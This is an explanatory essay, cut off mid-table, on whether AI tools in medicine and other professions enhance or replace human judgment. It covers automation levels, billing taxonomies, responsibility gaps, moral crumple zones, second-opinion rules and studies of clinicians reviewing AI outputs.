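# Enhancement or replacement: AI, human judgment and responsibility in medicine, teaching and science

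## What separates helping a person judge from judging in their place?

A judgment is a conclusion about a particular case that someone reaches by weighing considerations no fixed rule fully settles. Doctors judge whether a spot on a scan needs a biopsy, teachers judge what mark an essay deserves, and scientists judge whether a paper's data support its claim. Artificial intelligence (AI) now produces outputs of the same form, which people use in two ways. In enhancement, which professional bodies often call augmentation, a person still forms the judgment, but with more information or a second view. In replacement, the system's output determines the conclusion, even if a person formally signs it.

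The difference affects who has to answer when something goes wrong, which can involve two duties that people confuse in everyday speech. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and answer for it to others. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty for harm. They can fall on different parties. A radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) who misses a tumour may have to explain her reading to the patient and to a hospital review, while the hospital that employs her pays the damages. She may also have to explain a miss that harmed nobody, even though there is nothing to compensate.

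Suppose a chest scan shows a small spot in one lung. Most of these spots are harmless, but a few are early cancers. The radiologist can recommend no action, a repeat scan in some months, or a biopsy, which carries risks. Guidelines narrow the choice, but someone still has to weigh the patient's smoking history, an older scan and general frailty.

### Partner, clerk or judge

The idea that a computer might share in such work without taking it over predates any software that could do so. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses, choose the criteria and evaluate the results, while the machine did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, by looking things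 up, plotting graphs and putting other people's measurements into comparable form. He based his division of labour on this record, though he admitted that observing only himself gave him thin evidence. The computer would do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it usefully could, but with a "clearly secondary status" in both. People would also handle very improbable situations when they arose.

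Licklider contrasted this partnership with the large computer-centred control systems he had already seen. Engineers had tried to automate everything, had fallen short, and had left the operators with whatever the machine could not do. He called the result "humanly extended machines", because the people were there more to help than to be helped. From the outside, both arrangements look like a person sitting at a computer. A radiologist whose job has shrunk to clearing reports that software drafts is extending a machine in this sense. Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded that machines would probably outdo the brain at most tasks eventually, and put the productive period before then at 15 years, or perhaps 10 or 500.

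Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions. A device that gave correct answers without improving its user's understanding would therefore meet only part of the definition. Engelbart gave the example of an architect who designs a building on a screen with a computer as his "clerk". The computer calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Engelbart also counted training among the means of augmentation, along with tools, language and methods, and aimed to improve the trained person and the equipment together.

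While Licklider had divided the work by what each partner did well, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to divide it on moral grounds. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's typed sentences back into questions, and he was startled by how quickly they became emotionally involved with it (Berry 2023, *The Limits of Computation*). In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he grants that computers can produce judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, some of them correct, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The Social Science Research Council's short summary, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, presents the book's central distinction as one between deciding, which is computation and can be programmed, and choosing,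 which comes from judgment and includes non-mathematical factors such as emotion. Weizenbaum argued that because nobody knew how to make a computer wise, nobody should give it a task that demands wisdom. This is a claim about what computers ought to do, so a more accurate machine does not by itself refute it.

The argument only partly fits the lung scan. Whether the spot is cancer is a question of fact that a biopsy or a later scan can often answer, so a doctor has reason to consider a more accurate reading, whatever its basis. Weizenbaum's concern is closer to the question of whether this frail patient should have a biopsy at all. He also described a computer's decision as a logical process with only one possible outcome, which fits the programs of 1976 better than current systems that learn statistical patterns from data. Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, considers the newer systems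 and still holds that they compute decisions and do not exercise human judgment. An earlier worry of Weizenbaum's depends less on the technology. In 1972 he wrote that no human was any longer responsible for "what the machine says", and that people therefore had no basis for challenging it.

### Stages and degrees

Most real systems do a little of both helping and replacing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave designers a finer scale by splitting a task into four stages that a machine can take over separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. For the lung spot, software acquires information when it retrieves the patient's older scan. It analyses that information when it measures the spot and estimates the chance of cancer, selects a decision when it recommends a biopsy, and carries the decision out when it books the biopsy.

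Each stage can have more or less automation. For decisions, the level of automation is usually rated on a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978. At the first level, the person does everything without the computer's help. At the next three, the computer supplies a full set of options, then a few, then a single suggestion. At the fifth level it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at the sixth it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At the seventh it acts and then informs the person, at the eighth it informs them only on request, and at the ninth only if its program calls for it. At the tenth level it acts without regard to anyone.

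A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI output before it takes effect, as at the fifth level of this list. The World Medical Association has a stricter version for doctors, the physician-in-the-loop. An autonomous system produces output that takes effect without a person first approving that case, as at the sixth level and above. In principle the difference is large, because if a busy doctor doesn't respond, the biopsy is blocked at the fifth level and goes ahead at the sixth. But there is almost no difference if she can approve with one click and doesn't read what she approves.

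The four stages also show that software can partly decide a case during analysis, which a list of decision levels misses. Software that highlights one spot on a scan and leaves another unmarked has automated only the analysis, and the radiologist keeps every formal power to choose. Yet she may be choosing among possibilities that the analysis has already narrowed. Parasuraman and his co-authors warned designers that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity" and can add coordination work.

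### How American medicine bills for it

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the set of codes US doctors use to report their services to insurers. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S* sorts software into three classes for use in wording those codes. The CPT Editorial Panel revised the appendix in May 2026. One AI code existed when the panel first saw the classification in 2021. The panel has since accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* (2026).

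| Class | What the software puts out | What the doctor or other qualified professional does |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Clinically relevant data, with no score or category of its own and no interpretation | Interprets the output and reports |
| Augmentative | A score, index or category that differs in kind from the input and contributes to the patient's management, with no independent conclusion | Typically uses it as one element of a wider service, such as planning an operation |
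| Autonomous, Level I | A recommended diagnosis or intervention | Uses judgment to implement or reject it |
| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation for management that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it beforehand, for instance after an alert |
| Autonomous, Level III | Management actions that start automatically | Oversees performance and intervenes if the actions should stop |

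These terms can be misleading. "Augmentative" here refers to a type of output, such as a cancer-risk score, and is narrower than augmentation in the general sense of helping a person judge. Level I software counts as autonomous for billing, but it would not be autonomous as defined above, because its recommendation has no effect until a doctor acts on it.

At Level I, the older text, the AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Taxonomy for Medical Services and Procedures*, required a professional's "action" to implement what the software proposed, while the 2026 text requires "judgment" to implement or reject it. The change matters more than it may seem to, because a professional can click to accept a proposal without judging it. The billing class cannot show whether the professional exercised judgment. It depends on the software's output and the role of that output in care, so a careful doctor and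 a careless one can use the same product under the same code.

Richard Frank, a physician who helped to develop the scheme, told the AMA that even autonomous devices would remain "under the judgment of the prudent physician". Level I requires that judgment, but at Level III his statement is true in a weaker sense, because the treatment continues unless a doctor steps in. She typically oversees a series of interventions and may never form a view on the particular one that goes wrong.

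### One scan, five arrangements

A hospital could handle the lung scan in at least five ways. The radiologist may read it and record her opinion before the software marks any regions. The marks may already be on the image when she opens it. The software may only rank the waiting scans by urgency. It may write the whole report, which she then approves in a batch with dozens of others. Or the report may go to the patient's doctor without a radiologist reviewing it.

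| Arrangement | Who forms the judgment | Who could stop an error | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks after her reading | The radiologist | The radiologist, who can compare the marks with her own record | The radiologist |
| Marks before her reading | The radiologist, so far as she looks beyond the marks | The radiologist, with no earlier opinion of her own to compare | The radiologist |
| Software sorts the queue | The radiologist, on the diagnosis; the ranking settles how long the patient waits | The radiologist, for a wrong diagnosis; for a wrong ranking, nobody until the scan comes up, unless staff check the queue | The radiologist signs the report; nobody signs the ranking |
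| Batch approval | In effect nobody; the draft settles the matter | The radiologist, if she opens the scan | The radiologist |
| Software reports alone | Nobody on this scan; staff judged earlier that the system was good enough | The patient's doctor, once the report is out, if something looks wrong | No doctor; the hospital or the manufacturer stands behind the system |

The same product, in the same billing class, can show its marks on a scan before or after the radiologist reads it. The order matters because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own information should have led one to reject it. Sorting the queue of scans involves a judgment about urgency, though it looks clerical and Licklider might well have given it to the machine without a second thought. If the software ranks a scan with a cancer last, the radiologist may read it perfectly but three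 weeks late. She still judges the scan herself, but the decision about urgency was left to the software, and no one is named as responsible for it.

Batch approval is a difficult case. Suppose a radiologist approves sixty reports in ten minutes. She has ten seconds for each, hardly enough to open the images, yet her signature looks exactly the same as it does when she has read the images herself. The signature is still useful because it lets the patient know whom to ask, and she may be more careful knowing that her name is on the report. But it cannot show that she reached the report's conclusion herself.

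If a radiologist approves a report drafted by software without judging the case themselves, no person has drawn the report's conclusion. This differs from the ways doctors have always relied on work they did not do. A senior radiologist countersigns a trainee's report, but the trainee has formed a judgment and can defend it when questioned. Doctors also act on a blood count without repeating it, but the count is a measurement, and someone still has to draw a conclusion from it.

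A record of constant agreement does not prove that the software has taken over, either. A good system and a good radiologist will agree about nearly every scan, so overrides (a person's decisions to reject or change an AI output) would be rare whether the doctor reads every image or none.

### Three tests

Better evidence comes from asking what the person could have done, and with what.

*Could the person have reached another conclusion?* The radiologist needs permission to depart from the AI's output, and in practice she lacks it if her hospital counts every override against her. She also needs the skill to see when the output is wrong. An experimenter can check this by planting wrong outputs among right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones radiologists reject. A radiologist who rejects none of them could not really have reached another conclusion, even if the rules allowed it.

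*Did they have the information and time to do so?* For the lung spot, she needs the images themselves, the older scan and the patient's history, since a draft report alone gives her nothing to check it against. Computer logs of which images she opened, and for how long, are fair evidence. They can show that she did not look, but five minutes spent on a scan does not prove that she thought about it, because she may still have followed the marks.

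One test is whether the person can give reasons of their own. A doctor who says "the spot has not grown in two years" is giving a reason about the patient that another doctor can check, whereas "the software scored it low" relies on trust in the software. This test is the hardest to apply fairly, because experienced radiologists recognise much at a glance and can explain it only later, if at all, while anyone can produce a plausible reason for a conclusion they merely accepted. Reasons a doctor writes down before seeing the software's output therefore count for more than reasons she gives afterwards.

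The radiologist who records her own reading first should meet all the criteria. The one who clears sixty drafts in ten minutes fails on time, and probably on reasons. The definitions don't settle the case of the radiologist who finds the marks already on the image, and we would have to observe real radiologists to decide it.

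## Who is responsible when a machine has shaped the decision?

Suppose the software drafts a report that calls the lung spot harmless, and the radiologist approves it. A year later the patient's doctor discovers that the spot was an early cancer, which has since spread. Philosophers usually set two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for a harm like this. The person must have had control, meaning she could freely choose among real alternatives, and she must have known the relevant facts or been in a position to know them.

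AI advice can weaken both control and knowledge. The radiologist has less control if her hospital expects sixty approvals in ten minutes or counts overrides against her. She knows less because she cannot see how the software arrived at "harmless" and may not know which kinds of scan it tends to get wrong. Neither automatically excuses her. She is responsible for her ignorance if she had time to open the images and didn't, but much of the fault is the hospital's if it gave her only ten seconds.

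### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets these conditions, because nobody had enough control or knowledge. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines regularly produce such harms. He began with ordinary machines, where the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because it describes what the machine will do. If a man uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. An operator with less control has less responsibility. A technician on Earth might steer a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, using signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is at fault and society bears the cost.

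Learning machines upset this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but the people who train a neural network can only test it from outside, because it contains no list of what it has learned. A machine that keeps learning in use does so by trial and error, so its maker has to permit errors. Matthias imagined a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building ordered it. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, and concluded that it would have to find a way to deal with harms that nobody sufficiently controlled.

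One of Matthias's examples, similar to the lung scan, is a system that looks for cancer cells in microscope images of lung biopsies, for use in places without a senior pathologist. Its designers made missed cancers highly improbable by accepting more false alarms. Matthias considered having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but dismissed the idea in a footnote, arguing that nobody would need the machine if every machine could have an expert to control it.

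That is too hasty for a hospital that has radiologists, because a second reading may catch something the expert missed. But it fits batch approval rather well. A hospital that buys software to save reading time doesn't save that time if its radiologists still read every scan in full.

The argument is also weaker for a system whose maker stops its learning before sale, because the hospital can then find out how often that fixed version misses a cancer. Matthias denied that statistics help, because an error rate is no guarantee against a particular error. The radiologist indeed can't tell from the rate which draft is wrong, but the managers who installed the system knowing its error rate chose to run that risk and can be asked why.

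### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias had described only one of four problems, that of culpability, or deserved blame. The other three involve the explanations people owe one another, the explanations public bodies owe citizens, and the duty of professionals to prevent harm. AI can undermine each of these separately.

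| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise with the missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | The developer, the hospital and the radiologist each have a fair excuse |
| Moral accountability | A person who can explain the reasons for what they did | The radiologist cannot tell the patient why the report called the spot harmless |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its conduct to citizens | A public hospital cannot explain the system because the supplier keeps its workings secret |
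| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | The managers who chose the software looked only at how fast it was |

The culpability gap is older than AI. In a large bureaucracy or company, many people may each contribute a little to a harm that none of them could have foreseen, which political theorists call the problem of many hands. AI adds more contributors and makes it harder for any of them to predict the result. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci expected that people who can regularly avoid blame will take less care, and that victims will find it harder to get compensation.

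Santoni de Sio and Mecacci illustrate the moral accountability gap with a doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient. The gap can exist even when the diagnosis is correct. The public accountability gap has more to do with who holds discretion. Officials who once decided cases face to face lose that power to programmers and data analysts, often at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), in which contractors running welfare systems for some US states could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

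Active responsibility can fail in two ways. Some people don't realise that they have a duty, like a manager who believes that side effects are not her responsibility. Others know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or cannot resist pressure from above. A radiologist who dislikes approving unread drafts but does it anyway because the department is behind is in the second group.

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. An insurance fund could pay the patient without anyone explaining the error. Software that displays the reasons for its output could help the radiologist explain the error, but it would not give her time to read them.

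### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people used it to demand that humans, not computers, stay in control of lethal decisions. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) turned it into two conditions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that every outcome can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system. That person should understand what the system can do and accept that they may have to answer for it.

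For the lung spot, the relevant reasons include catching a treatable cancer and sparing a frail patient a needless biopsy, and the relevant facts include whether the spot has grown since the older scan. If the software cannot use older scans, or its developers adjusted it to produce few false alarms without considering the harm of a missed cancer, it fails the tracking condition. The radiologist's approval does not correct this unless she supplies what the software left out. She satisfies the tracing condition only if she understood the system's limits and had a fair chance to act on them. Otherwise, an investigator has to look at people involved earlier, perhaps the head of department who set the quota.

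This account distinguishes controlling a decision from approving it. A human in the loop may have no meaningful control, while an autonomous system could be under such control if its designers had built it to respond to the right reasons and someone stood ready to answer for it. Engineers and hospitals can therefore use these two conditions before any harm occurs. The conditions are less useful afterwards, because "at least one human" is an easy requirement to meet in an organisation with hundreds of people, and if responsibility traces to several of them, the account gives the patient no way to divide the blame.

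### The moral crumple zone

In practice, investigators often look no further than the nearest person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined news coverage of well-known accidents with automated systems and found that someone takes the blame unfairly, unlike in Matthias's cases, where nobody can fairly take it. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

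Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) explains that software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, yet US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and the courts have upheld this. Memex's *This morning's Observer column* lists others whom Elish's term describes, including the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. A few famous accidents cannot show how often blame is misplaced, or that these operators made no mistakes.

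A radiologist who clears sixty draft reports in ten minutes has her name on each one, but the hospital set the pace and the developer decided what the software would flag. Requiring a doctor to sign every report closes the responsibility gap on paper, but it may do so by creating a crumple zone, where the doctor takes the blame for something she had little control over. It is fair to blame a radiologist who had the images, the older scan and twenty minutes but still approved the draft unread, because she had control and chose not to use it.

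### Is there really a gap?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts those who have replied to Matthias into people who doubt that the gap exists, people who accept it without much concern, and people who think it a serious problem. The philosopher Daniel Tigard is among the doubters. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he rejects both the pessimists who want to halt the technology and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because he thinks technology has not opened one. In his view, holding people responsible includes demanding answers and changing future conduct as well as assigning blame, and this practice is flexible enough to adapt to new kinds of machine.

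This seems partly right in the case of the missed cancer. Even if nobody was culpable, the patient can demand an explanation from the radiologist, and the hospital can withdraw the software. But a patient who asks whether anyone did wrong still needs an answer. If nobody did, calling responsibility flexible doesn't change that, although it may show that this matters less than Matthias feared.

Others accept that the gap exists but deny that it is troubling. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges occasionally collapse with nobody to blame, and that society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. They argue that the same can hold for machines if the failure rate is as low as technology allows and the risk to each person is as small as possible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers have settled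 standards of care for bridges, while it is disputed whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. In the lung case, the hospital's best defence would be a record of sensible testing and monitoring, but without an agreed standard nobody can say whether that record was good enough.

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps in tragic choices, where every option wrongs or fails someone. People cope with these choices by pretending they were easy, by passing them to somebody else, or by making them and living with the psychological consequences. Passing the choice to a machine does less harm than passing it to a person, because no other human has to bear the burden. The argument could apply when two patients need the last intensive-care bed, but not to the missed cancer, which was a mistake about a fact that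 a better reading would have avoided without wronging anybody.

Others, including Kiener (2024), argue that AI creates "responsibility abundance", with many agents responsible for the same harm. Kiener accepts that the best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand. In our case the responsible agents could be the developer who never tested the software on patients with scarred lungs, the hospital that set the quota, and the radiologist who signed. Each may be answerable for a different failing, so blaming one does not clear the others. The danger is that each blames the rest. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, think that responsibility gaps do arise and ask the parties to fill them voluntarily by taking on some responsibility for harms that are not strictly their fault. A hospital might promise to investigate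 every missed cancer and explain it to the patient, which would help the patient a good deal if the hospital kept its promise even when the error was expensive.

More recently, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept of a responsibility gap defective and divides it into epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Roughly, the first occur when people don't know who is responsible, and the second when the control people have differs from the control they should have. The division is useful in the radiologist's case because the two problems have different remedies. If nobody can reconstruct who saw which image, the hospital needs better records, but records won't solve the problem if everyone already knows that she had ten seconds.

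Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about reactive attitudes, the philosophers' term for responses such as resentment and gratitude. People who think responsibility consists largely in being a fit target for resentment will see a responsibility gap when the patient has nobody to resent, while those who care more about explanation and repair may not. They could still disagree in this way even if they agreed on what the software and the radiologist had done.

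### AI as a second opinion

Hospitals still have to decide what a doctor should do before any harm occurs. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from how doctors consult one another. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, learn from each other and share responsibility for the conclusion. Kempt and Nagel argue that a doctor cannot do this with a diagnostic system, so its output should not count as a colleague's opinion. They propose a narrower use, in which the doctor makes her own diagnosis first and then compares it with the system's. If the two match, she can treat this as confirmation. If they conflict, she must get a second opinion from another doctor, a requirement Kempt and Nagel call the rule of disagreement.

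It is essential that doctors form their own view before seeing the machine's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, their own summary of the paper, Kempt and Nagel concede that doctors may be tempted to look at the machine's answer first and then "reverse-engineer" a diagnosis to fit it. They suggest appealing to professional ethics and using software that produces nothing until the doctor has entered her view. The software restriction is likely to be more dependable when doctors are busy.

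The rule would have helped a radiologist who suspected cancer and then saw a draft calling the spot harmless, because she could not simply have deferred to the draft. But if she had also thought the spot was harmless, her opinion would have matched the draft, so no colleague would have looked at the scan and the cancer would have gone undetected. Jongsma and Sand criticise the proposal on this point in *Agree to disagree*, arguing that a doctor has to justify her decision just as much when she agrees with the system as when she disagrees. Asking a colleague to review every case of agreement would cost too much, but a hospital could send a random sample for a second reading.

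*The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) compares the rule with two simpler policies, deferring to the AI and overruling it. Its test case is a 75-year-old with a small clot in a lung artery, chronic kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers close monitoring without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding. Clinical guidelines do not settle the matter.

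If the doctor defers to the system, she may ignore what the patient has told her, and she will struggle to give her own reasons for the treatment. If she always overrules it, she loses a comparison with many similar patients. As a warning, Pozzi and colleagues cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at the British theme park Alton Towers, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. Asking a second physician takes time, which matters with a clot, and that physician might recommend a third treatment. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor could instead use the output as a prompt to reconsider, and perhaps settle on a short course of blood thinners.

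Much of this criticism concerns urgent treatment, but Kempt and Nagel wrote their rule for diagnosis, where a radiologist who disagrees with the software about a lung spot can usually wait a day for a colleague. Pozzi and colleagues' more general objection is stronger. They argue that all three policies give one authority the final say, when the system's output is better treated as one piece of evidence among several. A doctor who treats it this way remains answerable, because she has to weigh the output against the older scan and the patient's history and can later explain how she did so. This also demands more of her than a fixed rule would. The case is invented, so it cannot show that patients do better when doctors work this way.

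### What UNESCO and the Vatican say

Two international documents apply the same principle to all the professions at once. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Recommendation rests mainly on accountability, although human dignity is among its founding values. Under it, states should ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal responsibility, at any stage of an AI system's life, to a person or an existing legal entity. People may hand over control in limited contexts because a system works better, but they keep both the decision to do so and the final responsibility. As a rule, they should not hand over life-and-death decisions. In health care, the Recommendation reserves the final decision on diagnosis and treatment for humans.

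The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova*, a note that two of its departments issued in January 2025, begins instead with the limits of machines. It argues that an AI system performs tasks but is not intelligent in the human sense, because it has no body, no relationships and no openness to truth and goodness. Only a human being is a moral agent who can choose freely and accept the consequences, so nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, however accurate it becomes. In medicine, the note also argues from human dignity that patients are owed a relationship with the people who care for them, and that AI that replaced this relationship could deepen the loneliness of being ill. It concludes that decisions about treatment, and responsibility for them, must stay with a person.

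Pope Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, a more authoritative form of teaching. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). That day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on the condition of workers. The new encyclical's subtitle, on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, puts the person first, as the argument from dignity does.

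The difference in argument affects who must answer for the missed cancer. UNESCO's general rule allows a legal entity to be responsible, so the hospital could accept responsibility as an institution. *Antiqua et nova* requires a human decision-maker, and the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop principle requires that person to be a licensed doctor. The radiologist with sixty drafts satisfies all of these texts if her signature counts as a decision. If it doesn't, nobody made the decision, but she still bears the responsibility that the Vatican wants a person to bear.

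## Does a person who checks an AI's answer improve it?

Hospitals that require a radiologist to approve each AI report generally assume that her check can only make the reports better. Simple arithmetic shows when it makes them worse. Let *a* be the probability that the software is right about a scan. Let *c* be the probability that the radiologist corrects a wrong answer, and *w* the probability that she spoils a right one. The final answer is right if the software was right and she left it alone, or if it was wrong and she corrected it. Accuracy after review is therefore

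*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review helps only if (1 − *a*)*c* exceeds *a* · *w*, which means that she corrects more answers than she spoils.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the software's wrong answers (*c* = 0.40) and spoils 2 per cent of its right ones (*w* = 0.02). If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 scans contains 100 errors. She corrects 40 of them and spoils 18 of the 900 right answers, so accuracy rises from 90 to 92.2 per cent. If the software is right 98 per cent of the time, the batch contains only 20 errors. She corrects 8 and spoils about 20 right answers, so accuracy falls from 98 to 96.8 per cent, although she is as careful as before. With these values, review lowers accuracy once the software's own accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *w*), or about 95 per cent.

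The formula gives all errors equal weight, although a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary repeat scan. A radiologist who lowered overall accuracy could still save lives if she corrected missed cancers and the right answers she changed to wrong ones led only to extra scans. The formula also leaves out her time and the value to a patient of having someone who can explain the diagnosis.

It also treats *c* and *w* as fixed, but both probably change as software improves. The few errors that remain may be ones that people also find hard, and the radiologist may lose some of the skill she needs to spot them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a paper about AI in research, lists another problem, which is that human checkers become less vigilant after seeing many accurate outputs.

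### Corrected and spoiled answers in seven clinical studies

Few published experiments include enough detail to calculate *c* and *w*. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the necessary counts for seven studies in which clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. Those counts imply the following rates.

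| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone (*a*) | Wrong answers corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*w*) | After review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Heart tracings | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| Bleeding risk, bowel video | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Inflammation, capsule video | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
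| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

In all seven studies, the clinicians did better with the AI than alone, but their review improved on the AI's own answers in only three. In the other four, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone, and the clinicians changed too many of its right answers to wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". They also prove that a team that changes an answer only when the person and the AI disagree can outperform both members only if each corrects more of the other's errors than it introduces. For the person, this condition is the inequality above in another form.

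The clinicians replaced between 5 and 20 per cent of the AI's right answers with wrong ones, compared with 2 per cent in the lung-scan example. The radiologists who read the knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, but their review lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.77 because they also replaced 249 right answers with wrong ones. In 238 of those cases, they had made the wrong diagnosis before seeing the AI's and then kept it.

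Five of the seven studies used simulated AI. The other two, on spinal fractures and colorectal lesions, used real systems and were both among the successes, though the spinal study had only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

The same pattern appears in the largest review of earlier experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine tasks measured in different units, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two groups' average performance by the spread of the scores. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but somewhat worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

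The relevant comparison depends on what a hospital is deciding. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the choice is between a doctor with AI and a doctor without it, and 0.64 is the figure to use. If the hospital is deciding whether to keep a reviewer, it has to compare the reviewed answers with the AI's unreviewed answers.

The averages combine very different results. The combination beat both people and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One team used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues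 suggest, plausibly but without having tested it, that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

When the task was to decide among set options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, they did better (*g* = 0.19). This gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Choosing an essay's mark is a decision task, while writing comments for the student is a creative one. In most of the decision experiments, the AI gave a complete answer and a person then made the final decision, much as the radiologist does with a draft report.

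Most of these experiments are older than today's language models, but the same researchers have since built a review of experiments on generative AI only, which AI agents keep up to date. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI still did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and still did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never measured the AI by itself. The AI agents that searched for papers and extracted the numbers may also have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

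Both reviews found enormous variation between experiments, so a hospital cannot predict from the average what its own radiologists would do. It would need its own estimates of *a*, *c* and *w*.

### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

A reviewer can fail by accepting wrong answers, which lowers *c*, or by rejecting right ones, which raises *w*. Radiologists have made both errors in experiments.

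The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues studied automation bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

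| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
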